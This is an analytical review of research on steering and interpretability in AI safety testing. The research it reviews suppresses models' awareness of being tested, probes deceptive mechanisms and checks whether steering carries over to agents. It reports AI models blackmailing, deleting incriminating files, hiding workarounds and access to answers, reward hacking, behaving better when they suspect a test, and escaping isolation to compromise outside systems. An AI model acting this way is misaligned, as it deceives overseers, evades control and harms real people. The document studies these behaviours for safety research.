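Safety tests often put a model in a staged situation, and a model that recognises this may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's risks and abilities released alongside it, describes an attempt to measure this effect by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

Anthropic chose 14 vectors. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Their labels included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations at the last token of two short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. Anthropic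 steered away from each vector at every token position.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Unsteered model misbehaves | Highest rate with a vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged opportunities for misconduct | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage tasks | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing ten random SAE features reduced these mentions less and never led to misconduct. Even with the most effective vectors suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage tasks.

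This is reasonable evidence that some of the chosen directions matter, because several of them produced misconduct and none of the random ones did. The evidence for any single vector is weaker, because with ten null results the estimated probability of a chance result cannot fall below 1/11, or about 9%. The random features also had the same length as the SAE vectors, but not necessarily as the four prompt-based vectors, whose length Anthropic did not standardise. Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths to produce visible effects without garbling the text.

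In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Without steering, it had refused and had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic treats the change as suggestive evidence that the model had silently recognised the test. Anthropic says steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning. It also cannot rule out that a vector mixes test awareness with a tendency to behave ethically, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to ethics.

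Anthropic also suppressed the vectors throughout 50 longer audits, in which another model played the user and the environment. Suppressing two of them increased several kinds of misbehaviour, mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. Runs with fewer remarks about testing tended to contain more misbehaviour. Anthropic points out that an internal representation could cause both the remarks and the good behaviour, or writing the remarks could discourage misbehaviour. Deleting or inserting the remarks without steering would help distinguish these explanations.

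Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the main result, which was that steering with one vector, testing versus conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour, while the other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. The steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's overall assessment that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar pattern for that model, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

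### A control vector about a bookshelf

The UK AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large open model. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, summarises the results. The team used the blackmail scenario, steered all layers at once, and monitored mathematics and tool-calling scores to check that the edits did not severely impair the model.

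Its controls were differences between pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or ethics. In one pair, a woman places a book on either the bottom shelf or the top shelf. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and many remarks about being tested. The effect was about as large as that of a vector built from descriptions of evaluation and deployment. Effects could also reverse as steering strength increased.

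The large effect of the irrelevant bookshelf vector shows that a large change in blackmail is insufficient evidence that a vector encodes test awareness. It does not show that the evaluation vector works for the wrong reason, because the bookshelf vector may happen to overlap with whatever the model uses to recognise tests. That would explain why blackmail and remarks about testing moved in opposite directions. As with Raj's null vectors, it would be useful to compare the evaluation vector's effect with the spread of effects from many unrelated sentence pairs at the same layers and strengths.

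Anthropic's random SAE features did not provide that comparison for its prompt-based vectors. The two sets of results also come from different models and scenarios, so they do not contradict each other. According to Smith, the institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under testing, but wants more work before anyone relies on them for safety claims.

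### Checking what the vector changed

Researchers can validate suppression of test awareness on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made it act as if deployed even when the prompt indicated an evaluation. This supports the method for that model, where the developers had created the link between awareness and behaviour.

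Vector steering may work less well in other settings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a trained marker in the model's output to track awareness that the model does not state. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, and vector steering did not work as well. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. "Deployment minus evaluation" may therefore be a poor definition of the variable that researchers want to change.

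Steering can also fail to show an effect because the model has little test awareness to suppress. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in a 49-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed how often it favoured its own preservation, while steering it towards awareness lowered that rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Only 0.8% of unsteered responses contained words indicating awareness, so the suppression result is weak evidence of what would happen in a model that often suspects a test.

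Several differently named directions can change the same behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in GPT-OSS-20B, features related to sycophancy increased test awareness about as much as features related to scheming did. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used a vector derived from prompts that attributed the grading to either a machine or a human. A commenter on another copy of that post, *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, suggested that the model associates "human" with honest and cooperative goals, so steering away from "human" would weaken those goals regardless of what the model infers about grading.

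Steering could even reveal the test, because a model that detects an edit to its activations has a new reason to suspect an experiment. *Steering Awareness* (2025) shows that researchers can train models to detect a concept added to their activations, though an ordinary model may lack this ability.

Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model had wrongly stated that these people were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Suppressing the belief in a simulation might reduce harm in a case like this.

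### Emotions and concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview combined emotion vectors, SAE features and activation verbalisers. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the results are hard to reconcile with each other if emotions drive the model's behaviour.

| Behaviour | Finding that Peiris cites from the card | Kind of evidence |
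|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions during a task | Positive emotion vectors increase them and negative ones reduce them | Steering, and correlations in unsteered runs |
| Reward hacking after repeated failure | "Desperate" rises and then falls once the model finds a shortcut | Activity over time |
| Covering up wrongdoing | Features for concealment and strategic manipulation are active, with no emotion vectors reported | Activity during the episodes |

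*White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, also reports that positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. So negative emotion seems to restrain one kind of misconduct and precede another. Peiris suggests that the model instead represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching. Emotion vectors would then reflect these features indirectly, because people describe these situations in emotional language.

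The first two findings do not conflict, because negative emotions can have different effects. In Sonnet 4.5, adding "desperate" and weakening "nervous" both increased blackmail, plausibly because desperation encourages extreme measures while nervousness encourages caution. The two findings also rest on different kinds of evidence, since the rise and fall of "desperate" in Mythos Preview is a correlation, while the result for destructive actions includes steering.

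Some of Peiris's other evidence is more persuasive. Steering with "paranoia" and with "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions, although one is an emotion and the other a personality trait. A careful approach to risk could explain both. In a less convincing example, "satisfied" became more active as the model presented an incorrect solution to an impossible proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people also feel satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe are correct.

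Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors to the cover-ups and SAE features to the reward-hacking episodes. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during a cover-up while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss the cover-up. The card gives a cosine similarity of about 0.13 between a feature for unsafe code and its nearest emotion vectors, so any one of them accounts for only about 1.7% of the feature's squared length ($0.13^2 \approx 0.017$). A combination of the 171 vectors might account for more.

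Reading both sets of activations would not show which one drives behaviour. To test that, a researcher could write solvable and impossible tasks in both a calm and a desperate tone, so that the situation and the emotional wording vary separately, and then swap the corresponding activations.

### Readers that describe activations in words

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes two cover-ups by Mythos Preview. In one, the model hid a workaround for missing permissions, and in the other it hid that it had access to the correct answer. According to Peiris, the first involved code that erased itself, and in the second the model widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. The card concludes from the active features that earlier versions of the model were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where the text left this unclear.

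Active features can show that the model encodes something related to concealment, but not that the model chose an action because the action would deceive someone. A feature may respond to code that hides a change just as it does to a story about hiding one. Peiris lists steering experiments for destructive actions and for features related to transgression, but none for the cover-ups.

An activation verbaliser translates an activation into a sentence. In one design, the natural language autoencoder, a language model describes the activation and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. During the cover-up of the permissions workaround, the verbaliser's descriptions changed from "escalating excitement" to "cleanup to avoid detection".

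Such descriptions can suggest hypotheses nobody had thought to test. They are weak evidence alone, because a description can support reconstruction even if some of its statements are false. *White-Box Interpretability* notes that the technique may confabulate, and that Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that recurs across token positions. Relying on recurrence reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a verbaliser repeatedly mentions avoiding detection, the next step would be to find a direction for that concept, remove it, and check whether the agent still hides its work.

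### What would show a deceptive mechanism

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, starts with a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether it announces an insider trade, and the second whether it announces that it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, but nothing in the machine selects the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires a system to misrepresent what it knows with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective, which may come from outside the system.

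He identifies four inferences that go beyond the evidence.

| Observation | Inference | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model names a number it "secretly chose" earlier | It had already chosen that number | The later question produced the answer |
| The model gives a false answer | It preferred that answer | Random sampling picked a less likely token |
| The model prefers a false answer | It prefers the answer because it misleads | The model made an ordinary mistake |
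| The model deceives someone to reach a goal | The goal or strategy is its own | The prompt or the training data supplied it |

Shkolnikov tested these on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the number game, the text before the final question was identical in every run. The activations were therefore identical too, so the runs could not contain different secret choices, yet the answers were spread across all ten options. When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% probability. The models could keep a secret choice they were given, but they did not make one when instructed to.

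For the second inference, the models answered questions about an equipment log. Gemma's sampling settings allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases, and Qwen's allowed it in 31 of 480. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including answers that the model had scored below the true one. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the scores of the true and false answers before sampling.

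The third experiment produced the best evidence of a mechanism sensitive to deception. In its scenario, an automated trader called Alpha has used a secret tip and must tell its manager, Amy, whether it received one. Both models preferred concealment more when Amy did not already know the answer, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when questions were framed positively, but 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively.

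Another, simpler explanation for some of this effect is repetition. The prompt in which Amy knows the truth repeats that Alpha received the information early, which may make a truthful answer more likely regardless of what Amy believes. A useful control would give the same knowledge to someone who will never read the report.

Giving Alpha the objective of maximising returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov stresses that the effect should have reversed when concealment forfeited the gains if the models were pursuing the objective. The smaller increases in that condition could still reflect some sensitivity to the payoff, but he treats the comparison as exploratory because the models did not represent the payoffs reliably.

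These experiments change prompts and measure output scores, so they do not locate a mechanism in the network. An interchange intervention could. Suppose the algorithm is that Alpha conceals the tip if there is a tip to hide and Amy does not know about it. With $T$ for the tip and $K$ for Amy's knowledge,

$$C = T \wedge \neg K.$$

Swapping only the activations for $K$ should change the answer when there is a tip but not when there is none. A direction that simply makes the model say "no" would change the answer even without a tip.

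### Whose objective is it?

In his last experiment, Shkolnikov tested where the strategy came from. One prompt gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip, and another also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. The explicit strategy increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned first and he cut the reasoning off before the answer first appeared, the gap was still 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. A motive and an opportunity therefore did not have the same effect as an instruction, though this does not show that the models cannot devise such a strategy themselves.

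Shkolnikov concludes that, to his knowledge, no experiment has shown that a deceptive objective is the model's own. In most tests, the prompt supplies the objective. In the others, the model may have learned it from its training data, and the scaffold may sustain it by calling the model again after every failure. He applies this argument to an incident in which models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised outside systems. He considers the incident strong evidence of capability and of a risk to human control, but the task prompt had supplied the goal and the scaffold had kept the models working on it.

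This standard may be impossible to meet. Training shapes everything a language model does, so if an objective learned in training counts as external, no result could show that a model has its own. People also acquire their objectives from genes, upbringing and circumstances. Shkolnikov's description of the danger suggests a more practical criterion, which is whether a hidden objective persists when prompts and test conditions change. Researchers can test for that without deciding who owns the objective. They can remove the assigned role, change the scaffold and reverse the payoff, and check whether the same internal variable still pushes the agent's choices towards the same outcome.

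## How far a finding carries over to other prompts, scaffolds and models

Researchers usually use a few hundred short, similar prompts to find a steering vector or a circuit. A deployed agent has longer prompts, a history of earlier steps and different tools, and sometimes runs on a newer model. An intervention that reliably changed behaviour in the original tests may have a much weaker effect in the deployed agent, or a different one.

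### When a causal effect is transportable

In *External Validity* (2015), Pearl and Bareinboim studied when researchers may apply an effect from an experiment to a new population that they can only observe. They call an effect that carries over in this way transportable. Their method starts with a causal graph and marks each place where the two populations may differ. The marked graph shows whether the effect carries over and which data an adjustment would need. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), an effect is transportable if the graph and the available data from both populations uniquely determine its value in the new population.

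In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic $z$ is, such as age. With $P$ for the original population and $P^*$ for the new one,

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

Suppose steering corrects 90% of an agent's errors on short prompts and 50% on long ones. If 80% of the errors in the laboratory occur on short prompts, steering corrects 82% overall. If only 20% of the errors in deployment occur on short prompts, steering should correct $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 58\%$ there. This estimate assumes that steering works equally well in both settings on prompts of the same length, so it will be wrong if the deployed scaffold changes how the model responds to the steering vector.

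Some differences between settings need no adjustment. If two teams work with the same mix of tasks but one labels more of them "hard", an effect measured by one team holds for the other, and reweighting by the label would introduce an error.

Researchers who study agents can often repeat the experiment in the deployed scaffold instead of adjusting an old result. They still have to rely on assumptions about untested prompts and future models. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether transportability criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

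### What changes in deployment

| Difference | How it can alter the effect of an intervention |
|---|---|
| Context length | A vector added at every token acts on more positions, and later tokens can read from more text |
| History | The agent can copy a choice from an earlier step, so changing the original source of that choice has no effect |
| Tools | A request that calls for one tool may need another, or none, in a different set-up |
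| Format | A direction learned from one way of writing actions may partly encode that format |
| Edit strength | A vector that is too weak in one scaffold may garble the text in another |
| Model version | Further training may change what a direction does |

Several features of the setting usually change at once. For example, the tool-call vector had a weaker effect in customer-service conversations than on short coding prompts, but the conversations also had more tools and a longer history. To find out which difference matters, a researcher has to vary them separately.

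### Web agents that invent page elements

About a third of the time, the web agent that Aghzal and colleagues studied chose an action that was not listed for the current page. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not listed, although it could have clicked "Shop". Many of the invented elements were similarly plausible, such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find".

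Besides the probe on the last token of the prompt, Aghzal and colleagues trained probes at two later positions, and they steered along the directions of all three. The best results came from the layer 17 vector at the token where the model starts to specify a page element. They tested this vector with the original JSON list of actions and with a numbered list of the same actions.

| Steering strength | JSON list: errors corrected / valid actions broken | Numbered list: errors corrected / valid actions broken |
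|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% / 0.0% | 19.4% / 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% / 3.1% | 41.9% / 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% / 7.0% | 58.1% / 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% / 30.2% | not reported |
| 80 | 0.0% / 96.9% | not reported |

An action counts as corrected if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. At strength 40, changing the format lowered the share of corrected errors by 27 percentage points, from 35 of 41 to 18 of 31. With so few errors, the 95% interval on this drop is roughly ±20 points.

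Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction is entangled with the format. The numbered list may instead require a stronger push along the same direction, since the effect at strength 40 with that list fell between the effects at strengths 10 and 20 with the JSON list. Results at strengths 60 and 80 would help distinguish these explanations.

### When no small set of components explains the error

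Circuit research usually assumes that a small set of components and token positions accounts for a behaviour. Aghzal and colleagues call this assumption localisability. They tested it by amplifying attention heads and weakening MLP blocks that seemed involved in the errors. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of all heads in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the errors and broke 2.4% of the valid actions.

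Amplifying a single MLP block tenfold could make the agent produce erroneous strings such as "VA R-1000000000…", whereas its natural errors were well-formed names such as "Search make, model, or keyword". An intervention that causes errors may therefore reveal little about the errors the agent normally makes.

These results are evidence against a simple explanation based on a few heads and blocks, but multiplying outputs by a constant is a crude test. If the relevant heads copied the wrong element, amplifying them would strengthen the mistake. A local edit can also control the choice even if the computation behind it is widely distributed, as with the tool-call vector.

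Finding the responsible part of the prompt was also difficult. Aghzal and colleagues took cases where the agent wrote "Search" and added noise to different parts of the prompt. Noise in the action list lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.325, compared with 0.672 for noise in the task description. Restoring the original residual stream in the last layer raised the probability by 0.36, but a patch that late is weak evidence about the mechanism. The effect of the noise is better evidence that the action list matters, but it does not show which property of the list leads to the error.

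The source of the agent's choice also varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element earlier in the run. It could then recover the name from its history, so noise in the action list did not change its choice. Averaging over all steps would mix these cases with those in which the list was the only source.

### Why matched runs are hard to build

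Activation patching works best with two prompts that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues point out that an agent's prompt changes at every step, so the same patch at steps 2 and 8 has no common baseline. They call the missing property stationarity. A valid action and an invented one also make a poor pair for patching, because they typically come from different websites, tasks and histories.

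To create better pairs, they took steps with a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the model again. The model invented an action in only 38% of these cases. In the rest, it generally found another valid action, so the pair contained no error to explain. The successful pairs may also be unusual, because they come only from pages where removing one action is enough to cause an error.

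The two runs then diverged quickly. One step later, they chose the same action in 28.1% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. An activation copied from one run to the other at that point would carry information about a different page as well as the error.

Branching from a saved state does not solve this problem, because the later prompts still diverge. For patching at a single step, replacing the removed action with an irrelevant one of the same length would at least keep the token positions aligned.

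### Steering strength in chat and in agents

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, examined a common way of measuring how well steering carries over. Researchers measure the effect of a vector in chat, measure it again in an agent scaffold, and divide the second effect by the first:

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{agent}}}{\Delta_{\text{chat}}}.$$

A value of $T$ above 1 suggests that the scaffold amplifies steering, and a value below 1 suggests that the scaffold weakens it. However, $T$ can depend on the steering strength at which the researcher measures both effects.

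Suppose a vector makes a model refuse requests. Without steering, the model never refuses in chat and refuses 10% of the time as an agent. Strong steering can raise both rates to 100%, so the largest possible effect is 100 percentage points in chat and 90 in the agent. The vector reaches half of its maximum effect at strength 30 in chat and at strength 20 in the agent. If both responses follow a standard S-shaped curve, the effects at strength $s$ are

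$$\Delta_{\text{chat}} = 100 \times \frac{s^4}{30^4 + s^4}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{agent}} = 90 \times \frac{s^4}{20^4 + s^4}.$$

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.9 points | 21.6 points | 3.7 |
| 30 | 50.0 points | 75.2 points | 1.5 |
| 60 | 94.1 points | 88.9 points | 0.94 |

Testing only one strength would be misleading, because the scaffold appears to greatly amplify steering at strength 15 and to weaken it at strength 60. The full curves show that the agent reaches half of the maximum effect at a lower strength and has less room for an increase.

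Pinto measured such curves with about 200 prompts per experiment. The scaffold was a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The tools were dummies that returned fixed results. For vectors that induce refusal, these strengths produced half of the effect:

| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent as a share of chat | $T$ from weak to strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
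| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.76 | 17.53 | 99% | 2.01 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.01 | 20.64 | 63% | 10.05 to 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | not part of this test |

The difference for Qwen2.5-3B is within the margin of error. Pinto tested the ratio in five experiments, two of them on vectors that remove refusal, and in each it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Models with similar ratios could also differ in whether the agent needed more or less steering than chat. At one strength each, $T$ was 1.00 for Llama, where the agent needed more, and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B, where it needed less.

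Activations were 9 to 14% shorter with the agent's longer prompt in all five models and settings that Pinto checked, which makes the same vector a relatively larger edit. This would shift the required strength in the same direction in every case, so it cannot explain why Llama differs from the others. The evidence that Llama differs is limited, because it rests on one model and the interval for the difference includes zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths.

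Pinto also tried to predict the shift. The method predicted that Gemma would need more steering in the agent than in chat, but Gemma needed less. No validated formula converts a chat setting into an agent setting, so for now developers have to measure the curve in the deployed scaffold.

Very high strengths can distort even a full curve. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response was close to its maximum at strength 30 but fell to zero at strength 43, as the text became incoherent. The half-effect strength was 20.4 units higher in the agent than in chat according to the fitted curve, but 3.6 units lower when read directly from the data. Pinto excluded this result.

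The experiments do not show which part of the scaffold causes the shifts. Pinto planned to vary the format while keeping the task information fixed, but did not run that experiment. The chat prompt also contained an instruction favouring compliance that the agent prompt lacked, so the two conditions differed in more than the agent loop.

### Steering over many turns

A steering strength that works in the first response can fail later in a conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested steering Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns, with settings chosen from the first turn alone. The table lists the share of replies that were both fluent and related to the concept.

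| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance subspaces, the paper's own method | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, the best of the other steering methods | 52% | 37% |
| Contrastive activation addition, a common way of adding a fixed vector | 36% | 10% |

Contrastive activation addition failed because the model fell into repetition. The server also kept its cache of earlier computation, so the effects of steering could build up across turns. Every method lost some of its effect, but the ranking of the methods may change on other tasks because the comparison covered only five concepts.

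Training an intervention on longer contexts can help it keep working in later turns of a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) presents a learned intervention that edits the activations at every token. When the intervention was trained only on single responses, its overall score fell to 0.75 by turn 10, compared with 0.16 without steering. A version also trained on requests with earlier conversation in the prompt scored between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns. Much of the decline therefore came from training on single responses and then using the intervention in longer conversations.

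Whether a steered model stays coherent over several turns can also depend on how the method chooses which tokens to edit. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards compassion over ten turns. All three of their methods kept the replies compassionate. Coherence declined with the method that adds the same vector to every token, but remained stable with the two that edit a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

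Herbster and colleagues also report an encouraging case of transfer. They took an honesty vector from conversations about an assistant's past mistakes and applied it to agents playing Among Us, a game in which impostors deceive their crewmates. Steering the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with one method and to 80% with the other. The method that led to 95% had also reduced Llama's general abilities, so some of the gain may come from impostors playing badly. Bad play is less likely to explain the 80% result, because the second method preserved those abilities best.

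The same vector also worked after further training. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with the other. This is good evidence that the vector still works after one kind of fine-tuning, but a new model generation may differ much more from its predecessor.

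Small changes to a prompt can also weaken steering. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept each method's steering strength fixed while they changed role instructions, templates and languages. On a hallucination test, contrastive activation addition raised the control score of a Llama-2 7B chat model from 0.59 to 0.78. With an adversarial role instruction, the steered score was 0.67. In three other models, the same instruction changed the steered score by between −0.05 and +0.01. The instruction could lower the score even without steering, so a fair comparison needs the steered and unsteered scores under each prompt.

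### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

A reading of a model's activations that identifies why the model behaved in a certain way should help predict what happens when the cause changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, a system that searches model responses for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompts and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

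Gemma-3-27B described a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. The model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the inputs to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

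Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into prediction questions. An AI agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. A case counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

Besides reading the conversation, some prediction agents could use one of three tools for reading activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. This result held for two target models and for prediction agents from three model families.

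The tools influenced the agents' answers. In the randomNum case, a description of the activations mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped the agent recognise the cause. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

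This is evidence against treating a description of activations as a causal explanation, but not against steering or activation patching, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agents only to read activations. They did not let the agents intervene because an agent that could might approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their own method depends on interventions, since they determine every correct answer by editing a prompt and measuring the effect.

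Prompt edits do not show which components carry an effect. A useful extension would be to patch activations on some prompts and test whether the results improve predictions about edits to other prompts. This would measure how far the internal finding carries over.

The behaviours in CHIVE were mostly simple, and only about 9% of the prompts in the main source came from agents. In earlier tests, the same kinds of tool helped uncover behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. In those tests, the tools could reveal a concept that was not in the prompt. With CHIVE's natural behaviours, the cause was usually already visible in the conversation, so the tools had less to add.

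In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's use of such tools in system cards. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and testing them with interventions where possible. They also want reports to separate what a tool revealed from what was already clear from the conversation.

### Usefulness without a full explanation

Researchers often reply to these difficulties that a method can be useful before anyone understands why it works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging research by its results on measurable proxy tasks and starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering. In a companion post, the team argues that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding of a model.

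The web agent supports this view. If a developer steered every action at strength 40, the figures from Aghzal and colleagues imply that the share of invalid actions would fall from 32.6% to about

$$0.326 \times 0.146 + 0.674 \times 0.070 \approx 9.5\%.$$

If the initial error rate were the same with the numbered list, it would still fall to about 18%. The developer could benefit from this reduction without knowing which circuit produces the errors.

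However, the benefit depends on how often the agent makes invalid actions without steering. If only 5% of its actions were invalid, the same correction and breakage rates would raise the share to about 7.4%, because steering would break more valid actions than it corrected. At these rates, steering every action increases errors whenever the initial error rate is below about 7.6%. A developer could avoid some of that harm by steering only when a probe predicts an error, but would have to test the probe and steering together.

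The pragmatic reply therefore applies to uses where someone can measure success directly and measure it again when the setting changes, such as flagging risky steps for review, correcting a known type of error, and finding candidate explanations to test. Even for finding candidate explanations, a method is worth comparing with simpler ones. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

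The reply does not cover claims about untested settings. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure at the real goal. For example, a probe might detect deception in a test set by recognising the test's wording. Its accuracy on that set would be little evidence that it could detect an agent deceiving someone in different circumstances.

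A method can also be useful without showing why an agent did something. Google DeepMind's companion post lists rigorous investigation of harmful actions among its aims, which requires distinguishing between causes that may call for different responses. If an agent deleted a file because it misread an instruction, clearer instructions may prevent another deletion, but they may have no effect if it deleted the file to hide a mistake. If a steering vector stops the deletion in both cases, an investigator can't use that result to determine which one occurred.
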